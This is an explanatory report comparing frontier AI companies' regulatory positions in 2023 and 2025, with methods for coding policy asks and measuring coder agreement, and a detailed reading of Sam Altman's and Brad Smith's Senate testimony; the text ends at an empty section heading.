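# How frontier AI companies' public policy positions changed from 2023 to 2025, and how the change is measured

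## The companies, the documents and the political events of 2023 to 2025

Frontier AI companies are those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Six of them dominate the American policy debate: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In 2023, leaders of several of them asked Congress for regulation, and five of the six signed safety pledges at the White House. By 2025, most of the six were asking the federal government for light federal rules and limits on state regulation.

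The common reading is that the industry went from asking for regulation to asking for freedom from it. Axios described the change roughly that way in *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025), after a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked lawmakers to regulate the technology in 2023, but at the 2025 hearing he and three other executives wanted "minimal regulation and maximum government support". In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who testified beside Altman in 2023, calls the change an about-face and accuses Altman of trying to block regulation at every turn.

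Frontier AI companies' public positions changed between 2023 and 2025, but it is hard to establish how much of this was a change in what the companies want, partly because regulation changed too. In May 2023 the United States had no federal rule aimed at frontier models, so a company that wanted a moderate amount of regulation had to ask for more. By March 2025 one president had imposed reporting duties on developers, the next had revoked them, and state legislatures were writing laws of their own. A company that still wanted a moderate amount might therefore spend most of its effort asking for less.

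The government also changed the emphasis of its requests for public comment on AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sought comments twice in these years, each time through a public notice called a request for information. In its *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), OSTP sought help with a strategy to "harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI". The National Science Foundation issued the second notice, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), on OSTP's behalf, with the stated aim of ensuring that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hold back private companies. A company that only answered what it was asked would therefore sound worried about risk in 2023 and about regulatory burden in 2025. This is only a partial excuse, because companies could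 still have pressed for safety rules in 2025, when the notice also listed risks, governance and safety standards among the topics open for comment.

OpenAI was the only one of the six companies to testify at the first major Senate hearing, in May 2023. At the May 2025 hearing, OpenAI and Microsoft both testified, alongside AMD, which designs chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Comparing the two hearings therefore mostly means comparing OpenAI's positions in 2023 and 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the 2025 hearing, did not think the whole industry shared his position by then. He complained that many in the industry "foolishly have supported such paternalism", meaning testing regimes and government guidance on best practice (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

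### What a company can ask for

"Regulation" covers several quite different requests, and a company can back one while fighting another.

Licensing is among the most demanding kinds of regulation. Under a licensing rule, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases certain models, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a drug. Witnesses at the May 2023 hearing advocated licensing and transparency requirements, according to a memo the law firm Akin Gump (2023) wrote that day. A reporting duty is much milder, because the developer may go ahead but has to tell the government what it is doing.

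Preemption means a federal law or policy that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Congress could preempt state rules with a strict national rule or with no replacement at all. In March 2025 the lobbying group TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws about the development of frontier models "until national standards are adopted", according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*. Whether that is a request for national standards or for a long period without any standards depends on whether one expects Congress to act.

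A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels a company to make. The pledges of July 2023 are the main example. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies state that they "intend" to keep the pledges in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The document sets no penalty for a company that abandons its pledges.

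The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists to file a quarterly report, the LD-2, listing their spending and the issues and bills they worked on. They do not have to disclose whether they supported or opposed a bill.

### The six companies and their stakes

OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this technology to the public. By May 2025 it had more than 500 million weekly users and was building data centres in Texas under Stargate, a $500 billion project with Oracle and others, so it needed power and permits quickly. It also wanted the law to let it train models on copyrighted material. Just Security, a law and policy journal that compared the March 2025 submissions, reports that OpenAI called this a matter of national security.

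Microsoft is OpenAI's major partner and one of the largest sellers of cloud computing. According to Axios's summary of its 2025 filing, Microsoft asked for faster federal permits for data centres and energy projects, a stronger electric grid, and support for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards.

Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, trains models and sells computing power. It asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. It also warned that the Biden administration's export rules could burden American cloud companies too much, and it wanted the businesses that deploy a model, rather than its developer, to be responsible for misuse.

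Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Its requests look different from the other companies'. It wanted a government institute with legal authority to test new models for national security risks, action against the smuggling of advanced chips to China, and 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027. Just Security names Google and OpenAI as explicit supporters of preemption but does not name Anthropic.

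Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Meta therefore had a particular reason to worry about rules that make a developer responsible for what others later do with its models. A New York Times report, excerpted in RightsTech's *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* (2025), lists Meta, Google and OpenAI among the companies that asked the Trump administration to block state AI laws.

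xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok models. Its stake is the hardest to read from documents, because its founder had a more direct route to the president than a public comment. ABC News, in *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations*, described Musk in November 2024 as Trump's close adviser.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all asked for more electricity and faster construction. These are requests for government help or looser building rules, but readers can easily mistake them for a retreat on AI safety when they appear in the same document as a request to override state laws. A count of "pro-industry" requests that combines the two kinds will overstate the shift on safety.

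### The sequence of events

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within six months the White House had called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Senate had begun holding hearings. At the first, on 16 May 2023, Altman, Marcus and an IBM executive, Christina Montgomery, testified before a Judiciary subcommittee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, described the hearing as the start of a series "intended to write the rules of AI" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared on 25 July (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023), and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on 12 September (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

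On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce their voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which Musk had unveiled that month, was not among them. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

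On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs, how they protect the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not require a licence, but it made some of the companies' July promises, chiefly safety testing and disclosure of the results, legal obligations.

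Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 2024. His views on AI had been mixed; ABC News noted that he had called the technology "very dangerous" in an interview earlier that year. He revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration. A photograph in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump's call for AI deregulation gets strong backing from Big Tech* shows Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Musk among the inauguration guests. Three days later, Trump issued a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. It also directed them to identify anything done under Biden's order that obstructed this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind it.

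The request for information on that plan opened on 6 February 2025 and closed on 15 March. Each institution could send one response of up to 15 pages. In the notice, the government described Biden's order as a set of burdensome requirements that had hampered innovation, so its view was clear to the companies before they responded. On 11 February, 32 days before the deadline, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The government published the responses on 24 April in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* (2025), from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing. Two weeks later, the Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing with Altman and Smith, titled "Winning the AI Race".

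The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 23 July. By then Congress had left preemption of state AI laws out of a large budget bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* reports, and the plan took a softer line. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they distribute AI-related funding, but that the federal government not interfere with prudent state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. Alongside its deregulatory measures, the plan called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for the government to lead in testing frontier models for national security risks, which is close to what Anthropic had asked for in March.

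In December 2025 Trump issued a further order on the subject, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2026 the White House sent Congress its own framework. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* said it aimed to preempt all state AI laws. Preemption efforts had repeatedly failed as of April 2026, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*.

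### Where the evidence comes from

Spoken testimony to Congress is the most quoted evidence and probably the most overrated. The Judiciary subcommittee swore in its witnesses in May 2023, while Lima-Strong's lightly edited transcript of the 2025 Commerce hearing goes from the chair's introductions to Altman's opening statement without an oath. This difference has limited importance because an oath deters lying about facts, but a witness who supports an idea one year and opposes it the next has not committed perjury. Witnesses also answer only what senators choose to ask, in the time available. The 2023 record also includes Altman's written replies to follow-up questions from four senators, which are less well known but often more useful.

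Companies have more control over written submissions to an agency because their staff choose every word, and a page limit forces them to decide what comes first. The 2025 submissions are also the easiest texts to compare with one another because the companies were all answering the same notice by the same deadline.

Published promises include the White House commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These documents record what a company was willing to promise publicly. A company can rewrite its own framework at any time, and anyone who has kept the old version can compare the two to see exactly what wording was removed.

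Lobbying reports show how much a company spends on lobbying and which issues it lobbies on. Lobbying costs more than publishing a blog post, so if a company says it cares about a bill but never pays anyone to work on it, that is some evidence that it cares less than it says. But the spending totals cover every issue a company lobbies on, and AI is only one of many for Google, Meta and Microsoft.

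Companies have the least room to be vague when they take a position on a specific bill, because a bill contains definitions, thresholds and penalties. A call for "sensible regulation", Altman's phrase in 2025, commits a company to very little. But there are few letters for or against bills, since a company that dislikes a bill can stay silent, ask for amendments until little of it remains, or let a trade group like TechNet object.

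## How to tell a change of wording from a change of position

A company that asks for "safety testing" of AI models in 2023 and "security testing" in 2025 may have changed what it wants from the government, or it may want the same thing and have adopted a new administration's vocabulary. It is safer to break each ask (one specific request to a government) into parts and compare them than to judge by feel, as readers tend to do. A reader who already thinks the industry has turned against regulation will usually see a change of position.

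Six details define a policy request: who must act, what they must do, whether the rule is binding, what triggers it, who enforces it, and which level of government acts. A company has changed its position if any of these details differs between the two years being compared, and has only reframed it if the wording alone differs.

Most of these fields come from the Institutional Grammar, a method Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed in 1995 for breaking rules into standard components. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) lists the components of a rule about conduct: an actor, an action, the thing acted on, a word like "must" or "may", the conditions, and the penalty for breaking the rule, called the "or else". *IG Parser* (2025), a guide to software for this kind of coding, gives the example of a traffic rule in which drivers are the actor, "must" makes the rule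 binding, and the red light is the condition. The grammar has no separate component for the level of government. Coding AI policy positions requires one, because a company can support a rule from Congress and oppose the same rule from a state legislature.

### A worked example

The three sentences below are invented, and no company wrote them.

- Original: "In the interest of public safety, the developer of a very large AI model must obtain a licence from a federal agency before releasing it."
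- Version A: "In the interest of public security, the developer of a very large AI model must obtain a licence from a federal agency before releasing it."
- Version B: "In the interest of public safety, the developer of a very large AI model may volunteer for testing by a federal agency before releasing it."

| Field | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developer | Developer | Developer |
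| What they must do | Obtain a licence | Obtain a licence | Take a test |
| Is it binding? | Yes ("must") | Yes ("must") | No ("may") |
| What triggers it | Release of a very large model | Release of a very large model | Release of a very large model |
| Who enforces it | Federal agency | Federal agency | Nobody |
| Level of government | Federal | Federal | Federal |

Version A changes only the framing. Version B changes three fields, and the developer no longer needs anyone's permission. Counting the word "safety" would give the wrong result for both, showing a shift in Version A and none in Version B. Automated text measures in general risk this kind of error. Scoring a text by its goals has a similar weakness. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a proposal emphasises aims such as safety, national security or civil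 rights. This is useful for sorting hundreds of bills, but a licensing rule and a voluntary programme can get similar safety scores because both can emphasise safety heavily.

The swap in Version A leaves the position unchanged only because the word is in the phrase that gives the reason for the rule. If the original had said that developers "must pass a safety test", changing "safety" to "security" would alter what they have to do, since a security test might look for stolen model weights and ignore harm to users. Coders therefore have to identify a word's field before deciding whether changing it matters.

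Reframing is still worth recording separately. In 1993, the communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, which influences how people define the problem and which remedy they prefer. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) draw on older work by Norman Fairclough and Maarten Hajer to argue that a leading developer's choice of words influences which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. A company that always says "security" may end up with different regulators from one that says "safety", even if both now ask for the same policies.

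The hardest field to code is whether a rule is binding. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which tracks changes in companies' own safety frameworks, ranks wording by how binding it is. "Must", "will" and plain statements of current practice rank highest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Zhu also counts dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" as a real change, but not dropping one that follows "for example".

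In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) use a stricter scale than Zhu's, on which a policy can allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They find that OpenAI's framework demands no risk evaluations, because the chief executive can bypass them. A commitment worded with "will" that nobody can enforce therefore ranks at the top of Zhu's scale but below the top of theirs. Coding the strength of the verb and the identity of the enforcer in separate fields preserves both.

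A change can also strengthen a position, weaken it, or do both. When a commitment gets stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it as mixed. That rule is too severe for what companies ask of governments. A company that moves from "states should require audits" to "Congress should require audits and override the states" has changed its position on the level of government. Whether the new position is weaker depends on how strict the federal audits would be, so it is better to report each field separately.

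### Cheap talk, costly signals and decoupling

Even when a company's request is clear, the company may not mean it. Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct effect on what anyone gains or loses. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, though the employer does not. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if a demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

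In a middle case, Sally wants to exaggerate a little, but not so much that she lands in a job she cannot do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker in this position will report only a rough range. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the rougher the range has to be. We should therefore expect a company that partly shares a regulator's goals to be vague.

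A chief executive who called for regulation before worried senators in 2023 was close to Sally's second case, because the call made a good impression whether or not the company wanted regulation. Testimony from 2025 calls for the same caution, because a call for light rules suited the committee's chairman. When two statements contradict each other but each pleased its audience, they are good evidence that the audience changed and weak evidence of what the company wants. Testimony deserves more weight when a witness tells senators something unwelcome, or gives enough detail to fill the six fields.

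*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the classic account of how people get around this problem by doing something that an insincere person would find too costly to copy. In Spence's model, able workers get an education that less able workers would not find worthwhile. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished two ways for governments to do this. Leaders can sink costs up front, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie their hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added installment costs, which fall due later whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs now and can recover by keeping its word.

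CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four kinds of signal to AI in 2023 and classed public commitments to test models as "tying hands". Such commitments tie a company's hands only if somebody penalises the company for breaking them. Marcus's accusation that Altman reversed his position is a penalty of sorts, but a large company can easily bear it.

Lobbying money is a sunk cost, so it is better evidence of a company's position than talk, but only if the sum is large for that company. An amount that would strain a small charity is very weak evidence of Google's position. In Quek's experiments, a large sunk cost made a signal more credible than a free one, but a small sunk cost did not. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster 2020) lists lobbyists' small contributions among the political gestures that can be costless and inconsequential.

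A position on a named bill deserves the most weight of the three, if the bill might pass. A company that backs such a bill may have to comply with it, and one that opposes it gives critics a specific text to quote. Supporting a bill that has no chance of passing carries little risk. Foster counts legislators' cosponsorship of bills among symbolic gestures for the same reason.

Even a costly and detailed promise may not describe what a company does. Sociologists call this gap decoupling, meaning that an organisation keeps its actual work separate from the formal structure it shows outsiders. Zhu traces the idea to work by John Meyer and Brian Rowan in 1977 and Nils Brunsson in 1989. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public description of a model and its test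 results) after committing to share evaluation results. They also warn that a company with good practices but little documentation can look worse than it is. Decoupling can happen without anyone lying, since the people who write a policy paper and the people who hire lobbyists may work in different departments. Testimony and published promises are therefore evidence of a company's official position, but evidence of its conduct has to come from elsewhere.

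### Four traps in comparing documents

An omission is easy to mistake for a reversal. A company that asked for licensing in 2023 and doesn't mention it in 2025 may have turned against the idea, but it may also think the idea has no chance, or have had only 15 pages and used them for other priorities. Coders should record such a request as "not repeated" and count a reversal only when the company asks for something incompatible, such as a ban on licensing. They should also search the company's other documents from the same period. Zhu does this with safety frameworks, and counts a commitment as relocated rather than removed if it disappears from the main document but remains in a companion document.

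Vague asks are a problem because a company can drop or repeat them without consequence. "Sensible regulation" specifies no action or trigger, so nothing the company does later can contradict it. Repeating the phrase looks like consistency and dropping it looks like retreat, but neither is strong evidence of the company's position. The remedy is to count each ask's filled fields before comparing it with another. Frantz and Siddiki require a complete rule to have an actor, an action and a context, though they let coders infer these from the surrounding text. An ask that doesn't meet this standard belongs in a separate category of general endorsements, which can't be scored as reversed.

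A company can also endorse regulation in general while opposing every actual bill. It can favour licensing and dislike each licensing bill so far without contradiction, but a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without ever having to live under it would behave the same way. Recording which field of each bill the company objects to helps to separate the two. If it opposes five bills, each time because a state would act instead of Congress, its position is coherent and implies that it would accept a federal version. If it objects to the trigger in one bill, the enforcer in the next and the required action in a third, and never proposes wording it could accept, its endorsement is almost no evidence that it would accept regulation.

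Documents of different types are not comparable, because a document's type affects its wording regardless of the company's position. Wilfley and colleagues found a form of the word "ethics" in 3.8% of articles on OpenAI's website (16 of 424) and 17.2% of research publications (31 of 180). A reader who compared a 2023 paper with a 2025 web article could easily conclude that OpenAI had stopped talking about ethics when only the document type had changed.

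Who is listening also affects how believable a statement is. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) considers a firm that wants lenders to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Neither can trust what the firm tells them in private, but the firm may become believable when both are listening, because a lie that helps it with one hurts it with the other. A second audience can also prevent honest communication, as when diplomats posture because the public is watching. A company's warning to Congress about dangerous models also reaches its customers and investors, so it is a different kind of statement from the same warning in a private meeting.

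Coders should compare documents of the same type, such as testimony with testimony and agency comments with agency comments, and if possible from the same speaker in both years. They should also note the question each document was written to answer, because the White House asked different questions in 2023 and 2025.

### Checking that two readers agree

All of this depends on judgment, so two people should code the same asks independently and compare results. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but two coders who guessed would agree fairly often too. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that:

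κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share one would expect by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose that two coders sort 100 pairs of asks, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: reframing | Coder B: change of position |
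|---|---|---|
| Coder A: reframing | 45 | 15 |
| Coder A: change of position | 5 | 35 |

Coders A and B agree on 80 of 100 pairs, so the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, is 0.80. Coder A chose "reframing" 60% of the time and Coder B 50%. By chance they would both choose it in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases, and both choose "change of position" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

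Now suppose that changes of position are rare. Both coders call the same 80 of 100 pairs reframing, and each finds 10 changes of position, but never in the same pair. They still agree 80% of the time. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. The 80% figure does not show that the coders never agreed on a change of position, which is what the study wanted to find.

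*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that two coders gave the same score in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%, and calls this substantial agreement. That rate does not correct for agreement by chance. Kappa does, and for yes-or-no scores it would be about 0.51 if both coders split their scores evenly, but about 0.24 if both said "no" 80% of the time.

Kappa can also understate agreement when nearly every case falls under one label. Zhu used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, on 249 disputed cases. The second round of coding matched the first on 93% of decisions about whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43, below Klaus Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Alpha was low because 93% of the cases were material, which made chance agreement very high. Researchers should therefore publish the full table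 of counts beside the coefficient.

Coders can apply bad rules consistently, so high agreement between them doesn't show that the rules are good. Zhu was the only human coder in *Silent Revision*. The others were language models, and Zhu names the lack of a second human as the study's most consequential limitation. Zhu also wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis being tested and settled the disputes. An easy precaution is to hide the company's name and the year from coders, so that someone who expects to find softening cannot tell which sentence came later.

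## Testimony to Congress in 2023 and 2025

Altman testified to the Senate for OpenAI in May 2023 and May 2025. Smith testified for Microsoft in September 2023 and alongside Altman in May 2025. Each man's two testimonies allow a fairly clean comparison because the speaker and the type of document are the same. Anthropic sent Amodei in July 2023 and Jack Clark, another of its co-founders, in June 2025. Altman and Smith both went from supporting government approval for powerful models to warning against it, while Anthropic's main requests changed less.

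### Altman's licensing proposal

In his opening statement of 16 May 2023, Altman said that government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful, but his specific suggestion was tentative. The government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. He became much more definite when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to Justin Hendrix's rush transcript for Tech Policy Press, Altman named three:

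- A new federal agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
- The government would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. A model would have to pass before anyone deployed it.
- Independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

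Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the licensing answer in the same words. The answer is specific enough to fill all six fields of a policy request: the actor is the developer, the required action is to get a licence and pass tests, the rule is binding, a capability threshold triggers it, a new agency enforces it, and the level of government is federal.

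Altman repeated the proposal to Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who compared AI to nuclear power plants and asked whether developers should need a licence. "We've been calling for this," Altman said, and added that OpenAI would be enthusiastic about an agency. Graham then asked IBM's Montgomery the same questions. She said she didn't think a new agency was needed, and that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Graham pressed her repeatedly and told her he couldn't understand her answer.

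Montgomery's refusal shows that a company witness could say no at the hearing. But Altman risked little by saying yes, because no specific bill was under discussion and the senators were delighted. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Blumenthal remarked that many industries say they favour rules and then dislike every actual rule, but he sensed that this willingness was genuine. Even Marcus, who sat next to Altman, told the senators that Altman was obviously sincere about his fears, though neither he nor the senators could check.

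The proposal was also narrower than the headlines suggested. When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that anyone could license a technology so vast, Altman replied that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across many fields, and not for the models of 2023. He said that this "may take a long time".

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a law would define the models it covered. Altman said the easiest method was a threshold based on computing power, which officials would have to adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour or to help create novel biological agents, though he thought it would be harder to write. Less capable models would face lighter rules so that start-ups, researchers and open-source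 developers could continue their work.

Altman also opposed some restrictions in 2023. He rejected the six-month pause in training that an open letter had demanded, arguing that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed length of time. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else" made faster progress, an argument that dominated his next appearance. He then said an agency might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not.

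### Anthropic and Microsoft in 2023

On 25 July 2023, Amodei made three recommendations to the same subcommittee. He said Congress should secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the model weights on the servers of companies like Anthropic. It should also create a testing and auditing regime that would require new models to pass safety tests before public release, with outside experts and government national security specialists doing some of the testing. Finally, it should fund research on measurement, because the science of testing AI was much less developed than that of testing cars or aircraft.

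Amodei's testing regime resembles Altman's licence more than the labels suggest. If a company may not release a model until it passes, somebody has the power to stop the release, whether or not the law calls the permission a licence. Amodei's third request also exposes a problem with both proposals. A government cannot sensibly require models to pass a test that nobody yet knows how to write.

Smith went further than either of them on 12 September 2023. He endorsed a framework for AI legislation that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had just published, including its proposal for an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. Their example of such a model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March and Microsoft was already selling, so the plan could cover an existing product. Altman had proposed licensing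 future systems. Smith also wanted "safety brakes" on AI that controlled critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid.

### The 2025 hearings

Cruz announced the hearing of 8 May 2025 as a way to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). Altman's written statement fitted that purpose. He mainly asked for much more infrastructure, meaning chips, data, energy and supercomputers. He also wrote that AGI would not reach its potential "unless it's safe", but the safety measures he listed were OpenAI's own testing and transparency, and he did not ask Congress for any safety rule.

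The most quoted exchange came after Cruz criticised SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), also includes his explanation, which journalists quote less often. He said that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that America would fall behind if it restricted any of these more than other countries did. He added that he was nervous about "standards being set too early" and wanted industry to work them out before a government body adopted them.

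Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He thought that "some policy is good" but that it could easily go too far, and he had become "more afraid" of that as he learned more about how the world works. He compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust that a plane is safe without testing it themselves. The comparison was odd because Altman had just rejected prior approval, and an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design.

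Altman also said in the hearing that "of course" there would be rules and guardrails, and he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that regulation should depend on risk. He objected to state rules because it would be very hard to comply with 50 different sets, but said one light-touch federal framework would be acceptable.

Altman was less supportive of technical standards than the other witnesses. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked all four whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Smith, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

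Smith agreed with Altman about prior approval and warned senators against "preapproval requirements", whether federal or state, which he thought would slow innovation. That is hard to reconcile with the framework he had endorsed 20 months earlier, whose central proposal was a licence. But Smith still wanted Congress to act on AI, with a lightweight approach. He pointed out that Europe had passed privacy laws while the United States had no national one, and that most American companies of any size now followed European rules at home. He said "You must do something", because the United States could not influence other countries on AI if it did nothing.

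Clark testified in June 2025 to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He asked for stronger controls on exports of advanced chips and for the federal government to test models for national security risks. Amodei's 2023 statement also discussed chips and government testing. Clark put more emphasis on China, as one would expect before that committee.

The table compares Altman's two appearances, since he made the most detailed proposal in 2023.

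| Ask | Altman, May 2023 | Altman, May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Required above a capability threshold | Heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" | Probably reversed |
| New agency | First of his three reforms | Absent from his opening and written statements | Not repeated |
| Safety standards | Government tests that a model must pass before deployment | Industry develops standards, which government may then adopt | Weaker |
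| Outside audits | Required | Valuable when companies use them voluntarily | Requirement not repeated |
| State laws | No request | One federal framework instead of 50 sets of rules | New request |
| China | A risk if regulation slows American companies | A central reason to avoid slowing them | More emphasis |

The entry on audits needs careful interpretation because nobody asked Altman about compulsory audits, and he did not reject them. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked him about independent evaluations "done voluntarily", and Altman called external testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. Smith had nothing to add when Hickenlooper turned to him.

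### Whether Altman's two positions are compatible

Altman's 2023 and 2025 positions are compatible, so his defenders can argue that he never changed his mind. In 2023 he wanted licences only for extremely capable future models and light rules for everything else. In 2025 he rejected a "heavy handed" European system, which differs from the licensing he had proposed, and he still told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough.

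The wording of Cruz's question supports this reading. It combined prior approval with heavy-handedness, the EU and losing a race to China, and few executives would have said yes to all of that. Altman's explanation also dealt mostly with training data, chips and infrastructure. He didn't mention safety tests for the most powerful models, so he may not have been thinking of his old proposal.

Altman's own forecasts are harder to reconcile with it. In 2023 he tied licensing to the approach of AGI, which he thought might be a long way off. In his 2025 written statement he called AGI a "weakly defined term" but said OpenAI was confident of reaching it during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029, less than four years later. By the reasoning he gave Hirono, a licensing agency had become much more urgent. Altman had stopped asking for one, even though an agency takes years to set up.

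Schatz distinguished European-style preapproval, which he said nobody on the Democratic side was proposing, from the guardrails that most people thought necessary. Altman could easily have replied, as his defenders do, that ordinary products needed only guardrails but the most dangerous future models needed a licence. Instead he said that he had grown more afraid of excessive regulation. This is the best evidence in the record of a real change, because Altman himself said his view had changed.

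The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's approval before release. Altman's 2023 proposal was stricter on this point than the European law he and Cruz criticised in 2025, so the comparison with Europe doesn't support the defence either.

Altman's position on licensing probably changed, but his statements don't prove it, because he never said in 2025 that he would oppose a licence for an AGI-level system. He still supported some federal rules, but described them so generally that almost any bill could be read as meeting or failing his description. Smith's change on licensing is easier to establish because the framework he endorsed in 2023 covered models that already existed, so he cannot say his support applied only to much more capable future systems.

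### The limits of testimony as evidence

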